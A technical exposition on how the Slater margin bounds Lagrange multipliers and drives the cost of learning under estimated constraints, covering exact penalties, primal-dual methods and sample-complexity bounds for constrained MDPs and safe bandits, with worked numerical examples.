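A learner who doubts its estimate of a constraint can aim for g_i(x) ≤ −δ instead of g_i(x) ≤ 0. Let v(u) be the best objective value when every limit moves from 0 to u, so that v(0) = p* and v(−δ) is the best value after tightening by δ. To bound v(−δ) for δ ≤ ν, mix the optimum with the strictly feasible point:

x_δ = (1 − δ/ν) x* + (δ/ν) x̃.

Every g_i is convex and g_i(x*) ≤ 0, so

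g_i(x_δ) ≤ (1 − δ/ν)·0 + (δ/ν)·(−ν) = −δ,

and x_δ satisfies the tightened constraints. The objective is convex too, so

f(x_δ) ≤ (1 − δ/ν) p* + (δ/ν) f(x̃) = p* + (δ/ν)Δ.

Tightening by δ therefore raises the optimal value by at most (δ/ν)Δ. If no x attains p*, the same bound follows by replacing x* with feasible points whose values are arbitrarily close to p*.

The multipliers also give a minimum cost. Any x with g_i(x) ≤ −δ for every i satisfies p* ≤ L(x, λ*) ≤ f(x) − δ(λ_1* + … + λ_m*). Putting the two results together,

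λ_1* + … + λ_m* ≤ (v(−δ) − p*)/δ ≤ Δ/ν.

The middle term is the average increase in the optimal value per unit of tightening. As δ shrinks to 0, it falls to the largest sum of optimal multipliers. The table gives the values for the example with x̃ = 0, where v(−δ) = −√(ε² − δ), and a tightening of δ = 0.00005.

| ε | Margin ε² | Multiplier 1/(2ε) | Bound 1/ε | Cost of tightening | Limit on that cost |
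|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.000025 | 0.00005 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 5 | 10 | 0.00025 | 0.0005 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 50 | 100 | 0.0029 | 0.005 |

In the last row the tightening uses up half the margin and costs 29% of the optimal value.

The largest available margin is also the furthest that all the limits can tighten together before the problem has no feasible points. *The Augmented Lagrangian Method Can Approximately Solve Convex Optimization* (2021) proves that if the limits can shift slightly in every direction without making the problem infeasible, the optimal multipliers are the subgradients (generalised slopes) of the best value as a function of the limits, with the sign reversed. The sign is reversed because raising a limit can only lower the best value.

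Tightening the constraints is also standard in proofs that later replace one solution with another. *Everywhere Learning* (2026), which studies training models under pointwise constraints, first solves a tightened problem over a broad class of functions, then replaces the solution with one that the trained model can represent. The tightening is large enough to offset the error from this replacement, so the new function still satisfies the original constraints.

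### When the estimate is off by more than the margin

Suppose a learner's estimates of the constraint functions are within η of the true values at every x in D. Every point with g_i(x) ≤ −η for all i then satisfies the estimated constraints, and every point that satisfies them has g_i(x) ≤ η for all i. The optimal value of the estimated problem therefore lies between v(η) and v(−η).

The earlier mixing argument bounds v(−η) for η ≤ ν, and mixing in the other direction bounds v(η). Suppose x has worst violation r, and mix it with x̃, using weight ν/(ν + r) on x and r/(ν + r) on x̃. Each constraint at the mixture is at most (νr − rν)/(ν + r) = 0, so the mixture is feasible and its value is at least p*. Convexity of f then gives f(x) ≥ p* − (r/ν)Δ. Allowing violations of up to η therefore lowers the optimal value by at most (η/ν)Δ. Together with the earlier bound, this puts the estimated optimal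 value within (η/ν)Δ of the true one.

*A Hierarchical Variational Inequality Approach to Generalized Nash Equilibrium Seeking* (2026) uses the same mixture to bound the distance to the feasible set in terms of the violation, showing that x is within (r/ν)‖x − x̃‖ of the set.

All this needs η ≤ ν. Suppose the learner overestimates the constraint in the example by 0.0002 everywhere, so that it reads x² ≤ ε² − 0.0002:

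- With ε = 1, the optimal value changes by 0.0001.
- With ε = 0.1, it changes by 0.001.
- With ε = 0.01, the estimated constraint is x² ≤ −0.0001, which no x satisfies, although the true problem has a whole interval of feasible points.

An underestimate of the same size instead puts the estimated optimum outside the true feasible set. With ε = 0.01, that optimum is at −0.0173, 73% further out than the true constraint allows.

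A learner who needs exact satisfaction can require the estimate to be at most −η, which forces g_i(x) ≤ 0. Every point with g_i(x) ≤ −2η still qualifies, so the loss in objective value is at most (2η/ν)Δ, but now 2η must not exceed ν. Suppose the constraint is x² ≤ ε², and the learner knows the left side but has to measure ε² with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. Averaging n independent measurements gives a 95% confidence radius of 1.96/√n. Reducing the radius to half the margin, ε²/2, takes 16 measurements for ε = 1, about 154,000 for ε = 0.1 and about 1.5 billion for ε = 0.01.

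Affine constraints also need a strictly feasible point when they are learned. *FADE* (2021) adapts a 1991 theorem by Alexander Shapiro on how fast the optimal value of an estimated convex problem converges to the true one, and it states Slater's condition with strict inequality only for the non-affine constraints. That is safe if the affine constraints are known exactly. But if the constraints are x ≤ 0 and −x ≤ 0 and the first is estimated as x ≤ −0.001, no feasible point remains, and any error in that direction, however small, has the same effect. For the same reason, a learner who estimates the costs of a CMDP needs a policy that satisfies the constraints with some margin, even though a CMDP is a linear program and has no duality gap without a strictly feasible policy.

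### Near-solutions and finite penalties

Many algorithms return a point x that only nearly solves the Lagrangian problem, in the sense that L(x, λ) ≤ p* + τ for every λ ≥ 0 whose entries add up to at most K. How badly can such a point violate the constraints? Let V(x) be its worst violation, or 0 if there is none, and let S be the sum of the optimal multipliers. Putting the whole budget K on the most violated constraint gives

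f(x) + K·V(x) ≤ p* + τ.

The optimal multipliers give p* ≤ L(x, λ*) ≤ f(x) + S·V(x). Combining the two inequalities leaves (K − S)·V(x) ≤ τ, and for K > S

V(x) ≤ τ/(K − S).

The multipliers must be allowed to exceed their optimal values. For example, minimising −x subject to x ≤ 0 has S = 1. With K = 1, the test is −x + max(0, x) ≤ τ, and every x ≥ 0 passes it, however large.

Ding and colleagues take K ≥ 2S, which makes the bound 2τ/K. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* states τ/K under the same assumption, but its proof gives 2τ/K, and the smaller bound is wrong. In the example with ε = 0.1, setting K = 10 = 2S and x = −0.11 gives a violation of 0.0021 and f(x) − p* + K·V(x) = −0.01 + 0.021 = 0.011, so τ = 0.011. The correct bound is then 0.0022, while the stated bound is 0.0011, about half the actual violation.

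With τ = 0, the argument explains why a finite penalty can replace the constraints. On D, the penalised objective f(x) + K·V(x) is at least p* + (K − S)·V(x). So if K > S, no infeasible point can achieve p*, and the minimisers over D are exactly the solutions of the constrained problem. Optimisers call this an exact penalty. A squared penalty is not exact. For example, if the problem is to minimise −x subject to x ≤ 0, the penalised objective −x + K·max(0, x)² is smallest at x = 1/(2K), which is infeasible for every K.

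Since S ≤ Δ/ν, any penalty weight K above Δ/ν is large enough. A weight that works for one margin can fail for a smaller one. For example, K = 10 gives the right answer when ε = 0.1, where S = 5. When ε = 0.01, S = 50 and the same weight is too small, so the penalised objective is smallest at x = −0.05, five times as far from zero as the correct answer.

Sanyal and colleagues build their algorithm on this penalty and say that a weight equal to the multiplier bound is sufficient, but such a weight can fail. For example, when minimising −x subject to x ≤ 0, the point x̃ = −1 gives the bound Δ/ν = 1, and with weight K = 1 every x ≥ 0 minimises the penalised objective. Their limit on the violation for convex objectives divides by the difference between the weight and the multiplier bound, so it does not apply at the weight their algorithm prescribes. A larger weight avoids this problem.

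But larger weights slow the computation. In Sanyal and colleagues' analysis of convex objectives, the number of gradient samples grows with the square of K once K is large. Abronin, Gasnikov and Dvinskikh (2026), in *Gradient-Free Methods for Stochastic Convex Optimization with Stochastic Functional Constraints*, find the same growth in the number of constraint evaluations. If Δ stays the same, halving the margin roughly quadruples both numbers. Abronin and colleagues use Slater's condition only to bound the multipliers, and note that any other known upper bound would work. Lagrangian methods similarly use the bound to keep the dual variables within a fixed interval.

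### Units and the tightest constraint

The size of the margin depends on how the constraint is scaled. The setting that runs at 74 °C against a limit of 80 °C has a margin of 6 in Celsius and 10.8 in Fahrenheit. The constraints x² ≤ 0.01 and 100x² ≤ 1 describe the same interval, but the second form raises the margin at 0 from 0.01 to 1 and lowers the multiplier from 5 to 0.05. A margin of 0.01 therefore means little on its own. The ratio of estimation error to margin is more informative because rescaling doesn't change it. A sensor error of 2 °C, or 3.6 °F, is a third of the margin in either unit. In the CMDP with total rewards of up to 100, a margin of 0.5 may also be small, because it is only 0.5% of the constrained quantity's range if that range is the same as the reward's.

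*Primal subgradient methods with predefined stepsizes* (2023) starts from a form that rescaling leaves alone:

λ_1*·(−g_1(x̃)) + … + λ_m*·(−g_m(x̃)) ≤ f(x̃) − p*.

Multiplying g_i by 100 divides λ_i* by 100, so their product stays the same. The paper then divides each constraint's slack by a scale M_i. If M_i is the fastest rate at which g_i can change with distance, the result is a radius around x̃ within which the constraint holds everywhere in D.

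The weighted form also avoids another weakness of the margin, which depends only on the tightest constraint. For example, with ε = 1, adding the constraint x ≤ 0.0001 leaves the optimum at −1, where the new constraint is slack and the multipliers are ½ and 0. But the margin at x̃ = 0 drops from 1 to 0.0001, and the bound on the sum of the multipliers rises from 1 to 10,000. The weighted form still bounds the first multiplier by 1, and only its bound on the second is poor. Moving to x̃ = −0.5 lowers the bound on the sum to just under 1, since the slacks there are 0.75 and 0.5001 and Δ = 0.5.

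In a changing environment, the episode with the smallest margin determines the uniform bound on the multiplier. Ding and Lavaei (2023), in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, let rewards, constraints and dynamics vary from episode to episode, and assume that in each episode some policy achieves at least the same fixed margin. With H steps per episode and a reward of at most 1 per step, every episode's multiplier is at most H divided by that margin. Suppose H = 20, and the best available margin is 5 in 99 episodes and 0.05 in one. The uniform bound is then 400, although the multiplier is at most 4 in the other 99 episodes.

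## Lagrangian methods when the constraint is estimated

The right multiplier turns a constrained problem into an unconstrained one, but it isn't known in advance. Lagrangian methods, also known as primal-dual methods, find it by trial and error. They choose a multiplier, which sets the penalty for violating the constraint, compute what the best policy does under that penalty, and then adjust the multiplier. The optimal multiplier is at most Δ/ν, so the search only needs to cover values up to that bound.

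### The primal-dual loop

Write the problem as minimising f(π) subject to g(π) ≤ 0, where π is a policy, f(π) is minus its expected reward, and g(π) is its expected cost minus the limit. The loop starts with the multiplier λ_0 = 0 and repeats two steps:

1. Find a policy π_t that minimises f(π) + λ_t g(π). In a CMDP this is an ordinary decision problem without constraints, in which each step pays the reward minus λ_t times the cost.
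2. Add η g(π_t) to the multiplier, where η is a step size, and move the result to the nearest point of an interval [0, U]. The multiplier rises if π_t violates the constraint and falls if π_t has slack.

After T rounds, the method returns a mixture of all T policies, which picks one of them at random and follows it throughout. The mixture's expected reward and cost are the averages over the T policies.

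Many practical versions only improve the policy a little in step 1 instead of solving the problem completely. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) point out in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that this has much the same effect if the policy changes faster than the multiplier.

In the single-state CMDP from the first section, one action has reward 1 and cost 1, the other has reward 0 and cost 0, and the average cost may be at most ½. The optimal multiplier is 1. The best policy always takes the costly action when the multiplier is below 1 and never takes it when the multiplier is above 1. With η = 0.1, the multiplier rises from 0 by 0.05 per round and reaches 1 after 20 rounds, and the policy breaks the limit in all of them. If ties go to the costly action, the multiplier then alternates between 1 and 1.05, and the policy alternates between always and never taking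 that action. The mixture's cost is 0.6 after 100 rounds and 0.51 after 1,000.

The mixture comes close to the optimal policy, which takes the costly action half the time, but none of the individual policies does. Knowing the optimal multiplier of 1 from the start would not have helped, because every policy minimises the Lagrangian at that value, including the one that always takes the costly action.

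### Where the margin enters

The interval [0, U] must contain the optimal multiplier λ*, and U should exceed λ* by some margin. With U = 0.8 in the example, the multiplier reaches 0.8 and stays there, so the loop chooses the costly action forever.

To see how U affects the rest, suppose that g(π) always lies between −G and G. Moving a number to the nearest point of the interval cannot take it further from any λ in the interval, so

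(λ_{t+1} − λ)² ≤ (λ_t + η g(π_t) − λ)².

Expanding the square and adding up the T rounds gives

Σ_t (λ − λ_t) g(π_t) ≤ U²/(2η) + ηTG²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at η = U/(G√T), where it equals UG√T. Since π_t minimises the Lagrangian at the price λ_t, weak duality gives f(π_t) + λ_t g(π_t) ≤ p*, where p* is the optimal value. Adding this over all rounds and dividing by T, the mixture π̄ satisfies

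f(π̄) + λ g(π̄) ≤ p* + UG/√T for every λ between 0 and U.

This makes π̄ a near-solution in the sense of the previous section, with budget K = U and error τ = UG/√T. Its reward is therefore at most UG/√T below the optimum, and its violation is at most UG/((U − λ*)√T).

A learner who knows that some policy has margin ν can bound λ* by Δ/ν and set U = 2Δ/ν. The margin then determines three settings:

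- the interval, whose length is 2Δ/ν;
- the step size, which is 2Δ/(νG√T);
- the number of rounds needed to bring the reward within ε of the optimum, which is (2ΔG/(νε))².

If Δ stays the same, halving the margin quadruples the number of rounds. In the example, the policy that never takes the costly action has a margin of ½ and earns ½ less than the optimum, so U = 2. Reducing both errors to 0.01 takes 10,000 rounds with a step size of 0.04.

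### Why CMDPs have no duality gap

The bound on the violation relies on strong duality, but a CMDP isn't convex in the policy. Suppose that in state 1, action A leads to state 2 and action B ends the episode, and that in state 2, A gives a reward of 1 and B gives 0. Always choosing A earns 1 and always choosing B earns 0. Averaging the two policies' action probabilities gives a policy that chooses A half the time in each state and earns ¼, which is less than the average of their returns, ½.

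Averaging their occupancy measures works better. The policy that always chooses B never reaches state 2, so in the average, every visit to state 2 uses action A. The averaged occupancy measure therefore belongs to the policy that chooses A half the time in state 1 and always in state 2, which earns ½.

Paternain and colleagues use this fact to prove strong duality, including for continuous states and actions. Let R(ξ) be the best expected reward after every limit tightens by ξ. Averaging the occupancy measures of the best policies for two values of ξ gives a policy that earns the average reward and satisfies the constraints at the average tightness, so R at the midpoint is at least the average of R at the two values. R is therefore concave, so some line touches its graph at ξ = 0 and lies on or above it everywhere else. The slope of this line gives the multiplier. As in the convex case, Slater's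 condition keeps the line from being vertical.

The result is older for finite CMDPs. *Finite-Time Complexity of Online Primal-Dual Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm* (2021) credits it to Eitan Altman's 1999 book on CMDPs and states it under Slater's condition, although it holds for finite CMDPs without that condition.

In practice, policies usually come from a neural network, which cannot represent every policy. Paternain and colleagues show that the loss is small if the network can approximate any policy closely enough. If the network's action probabilities in every state differ from the policy's by at most ε in total, the occupancy measures differ by at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.001 in each state can become an error of 0.1 in the occupancy measure.

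Long-run average rewards are harder to handle. Suppose there are two rooms, and at each step an agent either stays where it is or moves to the other room. Under a stationary policy (one that always uses the same action probabilities in the same state), the agent can move as rarely as it likes, but it cannot spend half its time staying in each room without ever moving. The occupancy measures of stationary policies therefore miss some boundary points and may not form a convex set.

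Yu, Baek and Lee (2026), in *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*, study the case where some policy can travel between all the states except those that every policy eventually leaves for good. They prove that the points of the occupancy-measure polytope that no stationary policy achieves do not affect the optimal value or the dual function. The achievable measures include the polytope's relative interior, which is enough to give the same optimal value, and all its corners, which are enough to give the same dual function. Linear programming duality therefore applies whenever some policy is feasible. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) reuses the theorem. Both papers need Slater's condition only to bound the multiplier, as in a finite discounted CMDP. Yu and colleagues leave open whether strong duality over stationary policies extends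 to CMDPs in which some groups of states are cut off from each other.

### Running the loop on an estimated model

All of this assumes that the learner can compute f and g, which requires knowing the transition probabilities. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, drop that assumption, and later work builds on their analysis. Their learner knows the rewards but not the transition probabilities, and it has a simulator that samples a next state for any state and action.

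Each step gives an ordinary reward and a constraint reward, both between 0 and 1. The expected discounted total of each reward therefore lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9. The constraint total must be at least b. The largest available margin, ζ, is the highest constraint total that any policy can achieve, minus b.

The algorithm has five steps:

1. Sample the simulator N times for every state and action, and use the observed frequencies as the transition probabilities.
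2. Add a small random amount to each reward.
3. Replace the level b with a slightly different level b′.
4. Run the primal-dual loop on this estimated model, rounding each multiplier to the nearest point of a fine grid on [0, U].
5. Return the mixture of the policies from all the rounds.

Standard error bounds apply to a policy chosen before the sampling, but here the policies depend on the samples. Vaswani and colleagues use the grid and the random amounts to bound the errors for every policy that the loop could produce. The grid limits step 4 to a finite number of reward functions. The random amounts ensure that, with high probability, each of these functions has a single best action in every state, better than the others by a clear gap, so small errors in the model don't change the best policy.

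Raising U, the upper limit on the multiplier, increases computing time but barely increases the sample size N. The error bounds apply to the reward and the constraint reward separately, and the total of each stays between 0 and 1/(1 − γ) however large the multiplier gets. U therefore appears in N only inside a logarithm.

### Relaxed and exact satisfaction

For relaxed satisfaction, where the returned policy may miss the level b by up to ε, Vaswani and colleagues loosen the constraint to b′ = b − 3ε/8. This keeps the truly optimal policy feasible in the estimated model. Even if ζ were 0, the policy with the highest constraint total would satisfy the loosened constraint with a margin of about 3ε/8. The multiplier in the estimated model is therefore at most of order 1/(ε(1 − γ)), whatever ζ is. They set U to 32/(5ε(1 − γ)), which equals 128 for γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.5.

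With S states and A actions, the number of samples this takes, up to constants and logarithms, is

SA/((1 − γ)³ε²).

The sample bound does not depend on the Slater margin, and no method can improve on it, even without a constraint. With 100 states, 10 actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.5, the bound is 4 million samples.

Exact satisfaction reverses the adjustment, so that b′ is higher than b. How much higher follows from the tightening argument in the previous section. Suppose the learner raises the level by ε′ and then solves the tightened problem to within a tolerance of ε′, in the relaxed sense. The returned policy meets the original level exactly. Its reward falls short by at most ε′ from the tolerance, plus at most (ε′/ζ)/(1 − γ) from the tightening. For the total to stay below ε, ε′ can be at most

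ε/(1 + 1/((1 − γ)ζ)),

which for small margins is about ε(1 − γ)ζ. Putting this smaller tolerance into the relaxed formula gives

SA/((1 − γ)⁵ζ²ε²).

Vaswani and colleagues prove this rate and tighten the constraint by an amount of the same order, ε(1 − γ)ζ. Exact satisfaction requires more samples because the learner has to estimate the constraint more precisely than the reward.

The two formulas differ by a factor of 1/((1 − γ)²ζ²). This is the square of the ratio of the range of possible constraint totals, 1/(1 − γ), to the margin, ζ. The table uses γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.5.

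| Margin ζ | Share of the range | Largest allowed ε′ | Exact formula ÷ relaxed formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 5 | 50% | 0.17 | 4 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.045 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.005 | 10,000 |

Exact satisfaction needs as few samples as relaxed satisfaction only in the first row, where the constraint has no effect. The margin can equal 10 only if b = 0, and every policy meets a minimum of 0. With a margin of 1, exact satisfaction takes 400 million samples instead of 4 million. At γ = 0.99, a margin of 1 is only 1% of the range, and exact satisfaction takes 10,000 times as many samples as relaxed satisfaction.

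The algorithm also takes ζ as an input, although Vaswani and colleagues show that an estimate is enough. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) gives an earlier primal-dual method that also tightens the constraint, and it assumes that some policy has at least a stated margin. Vaswani and colleagues calculate that, on their scale, this method needs 1/(1 − γ) times as many samples.

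Their loop uses on the order of 1/((1 − γ)⁶ζ⁴ε²) rounds for exact satisfaction, which is more than necessary. They require both the reward and the constraint to be accurate to within a fraction of ε(1 − γ)ζ, but the reward only has to be accurate to within a fraction of ε. Bounding the two errors separately, as in the derivation above, reduces the number of rounds to the order of 1/((1 − γ)⁴ζ²ε²), which saves computing time but does not reduce the number of samples needed.

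### Why no method can avoid the extra cost

Vaswani and colleagues also prove that every algorithm needs this many samples in the worst case. They first explain the idea with a choice between two options, where H stands for 1/(1 − γ):

- Option 1 has a reward of H and a constraint reward of b − ζ.
- Option 2 has a reward of 0 and a constraint reward of b + ζ.

The best policy chooses each option half the time and earns H/2. Let H = 10 and ζ = 1, and suppose the learner estimates option 2's constraint reward as b + 0.9, which is 0.1 too low. To meet the constraint under this estimate, the learner must choose option 2 with probability 1/1.9, or about 0.526, and earns 4.74 instead of 5. It can't assume that the estimate is too low, because if b + 0.9 were the true value, an even split would violate the constraint.

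With ζ = 0.1, the same error of 0.1 causes a much larger loss. The learner now estimates that option 2 only just meets the constraint, so it always chooses option 2 and earns nothing. In general, a small error of ε′ causes a loss of about Hε′/(4ζ). Keeping the loss below ε therefore requires an error of order ε(1 − γ)ζ, which is the algorithm's target accuracy.

In this example the multiplier is as large as the margin allows. Shifting a probability q from option 1 to option 2 lowers the reward by Hq and adds 2ζq to the constraint total, so the multiplier is H/(2ζ). The bound Δ/ν is also H/(2ζ), since always choosing option 2 has a margin of ζ and a reward H/2 below the optimum. A problem with a small margin but a smaller multiplier loses less reward when the learner tightens the constraint, so the lower bound doesn't apply to every problem with that margin.

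The full proof uses SA + 1 nearly identical CMDPs. From the starting state, the agent can go to any of S + 1 branches, each with a state that gives reward for as long as the agent remains there. In the base CMDP, the agent is slightly more likely to remain in the first branch's state than in any other branch's. Each of the other SA CMDPs raises the chance of remaining for one action in one other branch, which makes that action the best. The effect on the reward alone is much smaller than ε. But the agent also collects constraint reward while it remains, so the change affects how much of its time it can devote to reward while still satisfying the constraint. This shifts the optimal value by an amount of order ε.

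A learner that succeeds on all of these CMDPs has to rule out each of the SA alternatives. With ε′ = ε(1 − γ)ζ and a failure probability of δ, ruling out each one requires on the order of log(1/δ)/((1 − γ)³ε′²) samples, so the total is on the order of SA log(1/δ)/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²). The theorem applies to discount factors close to 1 and sufficiently small ε.

### Several constraints, average rewards and online learning

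Researchers have since extended these results to other settings. The table lists sample counts up to constants and logarithms.

| Setting | Relaxed | Exact | Range of the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted, one constraint (Vaswani and colleagues) | SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) | SA/((1 − γ)⁵ζ²ε²) | 1/(1 − γ) |
| Discounted, d constraints (Buckley and colleagues) | d·SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) | d³·SA/((1 − γ)⁵ζ²ε²) | 1/(1 − γ) |
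| Long-run average (Wei and colleagues) | SA·M/ε² | SA·M/(ζ²ε²) | 1 |
| Online, episodes of H steps (Liu and colleagues) | SAH³/ε² episodes | SAH⁵/(ζ²ε²) episodes | H |

In every row, the relaxed count does not depend on the margin ζ, and the exact count is the relaxed count times (range/ζ)², apart from the powers of d. This factor is the same in every row because the tightening argument uses nothing about the setting except the range and the margin.

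The second row comes from *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025). Their relaxed count has a factor of d because each of the d multipliers has its own grid, so the number of combinations grows exponentially with d and its logarithm grows in proportion to d. Buckley and colleagues mention an earlier linear programming method whose sample count grows with only the logarithm of d, but with S² instead of S.

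The d³ in their exact count looks avoidable. The bound Δ/ν limits the sum of the multipliers, and *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) restates it for CMDPs with several constraints. Tightening all d constraints by ε′ therefore changes the optimal value by no more than the bound for tightening one. Applying the tightening argument to the relaxed count of Buckley and colleagues gives an exact count with d in place of d³, provided that a single policy satisfies all the constraints with margin ζ.

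Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, study long-run averages. M in the table is the sum of two bounds, one on the expected time before a policy settles into the states it keeps revisiting, and the other on how much the starting state can affect the total reward after subtracting the long-run average. They approximate the average-reward problem with a discounted one, and the margin affects the horizon they need. With M = 10 and ε = 0.1, the discount factor they choose corresponds to a horizon of about 1,600 steps for relaxed satisfaction, and 128,000 steps for exact satisfaction with ζ = 0.1.

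Wei and colleagues also prove that the factor 1/ζ² is unavoidable here. Their lower bound for the starting-state part of M holds for every method, but their lower bound for the settling time holds only for methods that sample all state-action pairs equally often. Their upper bounds assume a limit on how much the discounted totals vary.

Liu and colleagues replace the simulator with real interaction, so the learner observes only what happens along the paths it takes. To encourage exploration, their algorithm adds a bonus to the estimated reward of rarely tried actions and subtracts a bonus from their estimated cost. It updates its model only when the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled, which limits the dependence between the estimates and the policies. Although this setting is harder, the rates match those for a simulator. The lower bound for exact constraint satisfaction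 also carries over, since an online learner can be run inside a simulator.

### Violations on the way to the right multiplier

The primal-dual loop doesn't prevent constraint violations during learning. A multiplier that starts at 0 can rise only when the current policy violates the constraint. As long as it doesn't hit either end of its interval, it equals η times the net violation so far, meaning total violation minus total slack. The net violation therefore has to reach λ*/η before the multiplier reaches λ*. In the single-state example, that is 10 for η = 0.1, or 20 rounds with a violation of ½ each, and 25 for η = 0.04. A problem with a smaller margin can have a larger λ*, and the loop then has to accumulate more net violation at the same step size.

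Starting with a high multiplier postpones the violations. From λ_0 = 2 and with η = 0.1, the loop in the example avoids the costly action for 20 rounds, until the multiplier has fallen to 1, and then alternates as before. The average cost over 100 rounds is 0.4, below the limit of 0.5, but 40 of the policies have a cost of 1. The returned mixture also meets the limit only on average, since the random choice can select a policy that always exceeds it.

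In Vaswani and colleagues' method, this does no harm during learning because the loop runs on a computer, using the estimated model. However, their sampling step tries every action in every state, including the dangerous ones, so it requires a simulator.

In the online setting, the learner runs its policies in the real environment. The algorithm of Liu and colleagues underestimates the cost of anything it has rarely tried, though it never estimates a cost below zero. At the start it has tried almost nothing, so it estimates the cost of nearly every policy as close to zero, and the constraint has little effect. The tightening is too small to compensate, at only ζε/(2H), or 0.025 for H = 10, ζ = 1 and ε = 0.5.

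Their measure of violation hides such episodes because it adds up cost minus limit over all episodes and counts the total only if it is positive. If the limit is 10, then 20 episodes with an expected cost of 14 and 80 episodes with an expected cost of 9 have a total violation of zero. Liu and colleagues point to a stricter measure, which *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* introduced. It adds up only the excesses, so the same learner has a violation of 80. But even if the stricter total were guaranteed to grow more slowly than the number of episodes, any particular episode could still violate the constraint.

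Yu and colleagues also let safe steps offset unsafe ones when they total the violation. Over T steps of online learning, their algorithm keeps both this total and the regret (the reward lost compared with the optimal policy) to the order of T^(2/3), up to logarithms, so the averages per step shrink like T^(−1/3). Regret alone can be misleading, because a learner can earn more than the optimal policy by violating the constraint. The bound on the multiplier limits this effect, since each unit of violation can gain at most λ* in reward.

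For their algorithm, Yu and colleagues assume that the learner knows the size of the margin but not which policy achieves it. The learner therefore knows how large to make U but has no policy it knows to be safe for the first episode.

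## A strictly feasible point that exists and one that is known

Without a policy that it knows to be safe, a learner has to gamble in the first episode. Slater's condition doesn't help, because it only says that a strictly feasible point exists somewhere. Papers on learned constraints often use the same name for stronger assumptions. It helps to keep three of them apart:

- a strictly feasible point exists;
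- the learner knows one such point;
- the learner also knows the value of the constraint there.

Each assumption includes the one above it, and each lets the learner promise more about what happens during learning.

### Why existence is not enough

Suppose there are two actions, A and B, and the cost limit is 0.5. In one possible world, A costs 0.4 and B costs 0.9. In another, the costs are swapped. Both worlds have a strictly feasible action with a margin of 0.1, so Slater's condition holds in both. The learner has no data yet, so it can't tell which world it is in. Starting with A breaks the limit in the second world, and starting with B breaks it in the first.

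Choosing at random doesn't avoid the problem. If the learner picks A with probability p, it breaks the limit with probability 1 − p in the first world and p in the second, so in at least one world that probability is ½ or more. Giving the learner the size of the margin, as Yu and colleagues do, doesn't help either, because the margin is 0.1 in both worlds.

If the limit applies to the expected cost of a randomised policy, the two worlds must also have no safe mixture in common. They have none here, because A must have probability at least 0.8 in the first world and at most 0.2 in the second. If the costs were 0.2 and 0.8 instead, an even mixture would cost exactly 0.5 in both worlds, and the learner could start with it.

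In *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, Sridharan and Yoo (2024) consider a learner that has a collection of candidate constraint functions, one of which is the true one. They state that learning without violations is impossible unless the learner starts with some actions that are safe under every candidate.

Even a known safe action may not be enough to learn the constraint safely. For example, suppose an action is a vector a, the constraint is f·a ≤ 0, and the learner knows only that the vector f has length at most 1. The action a = 0 is safe whatever f is, but its margin is zero, and playing it reveals nothing about f. Every other action violates the constraint if f points in the same direction, so the learner has to play 0 forever. If the constraint were f·a ≤ b for some b > 0, the action 0 would have a margin of b, and the learner could safely try short vectors in every direction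 and estimate f from the results.

The learner can also get information without a margin. With finitely many actions, Sridharan and Yoo assume that any two candidates differ by some minimum amount on one of the initial safe actions. The learner can then play those actions until it has ruled out every candidate except the true one.

The learner gets stuck when even exact knowledge of the constraint on its safe actions would not show that any other action is safe. If the best action it can establish as safe is worse than the best safe action by c*, it loses at least c*T over T rounds compared with always playing the latter. Sridharan and Yoo also show that this obstacle disappears if the sum of the constraint values only has to grow more slowly than the number of rounds, because the learner can then play actions that are possibly safe but not known to be.

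### Mixing a known safe action with untried ones

Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints*, assume that the learner knows a safe action, available in every round, and its expected cost c₀, which is below the limit τ. In their bandit problem, the learner repeatedly picks an action and sees a noisy reward and a noisy cost for that action only. Each action is a vector of d numbers, and its expected reward and expected cost are linear in those numbers, with unknown coefficients, and lie between 0 and 1. The learner may choose at random, but the expected cost of its policy must be at most τ in every round.

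Suppose the learner wants to try an action that could cost as much as 1. If it plays this action with probability w and the safe action otherwise, the expected cost is at most w + (1 − w)c₀. This stays within the limit as long as

w ≤ (τ − c₀)/(1 − c₀).

With τ = 0.5 and c₀ = 0.2, the largest weight on the new action is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. With c₀ = 0.45 it is 0.05/0.55, or about 0.09, so the learner gathers data on the new action about four times more slowly. If the learner has only the information that c₀ is below 0.5, it must allow for values arbitrarily close to 0.5 and can give the new action no weight. The learner therefore needs an upper bound on the safe action's cost that is strictly below the limit before it can mix the two actions.

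As data accumulate, the highest plausible cost of the new action falls, and the 1 in the denominator falls with it.

| Highest plausible cost of the new action | Largest weight if c₀ = 0.2 | Largest weight if c₀ = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues does this for all policies at once. It is pessimistic about cost, admitting only policies whose highest plausible cost is within the limit. The policy that always plays the safe action is always admissible, because its cost is known. Among the admissible policies, it is optimistic about reward and picks the one with the highest plausible reward.

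Optimism usually keeps the loss small. If the highest plausible reward of the chosen policy is at least the reward of the best policy, the loss in that round can't exceed the uncertainty about the chosen policy, and that uncertainty shrinks with data. With a learned constraint, this argument no longer holds, because the best policy may fail the pessimistic cost test.

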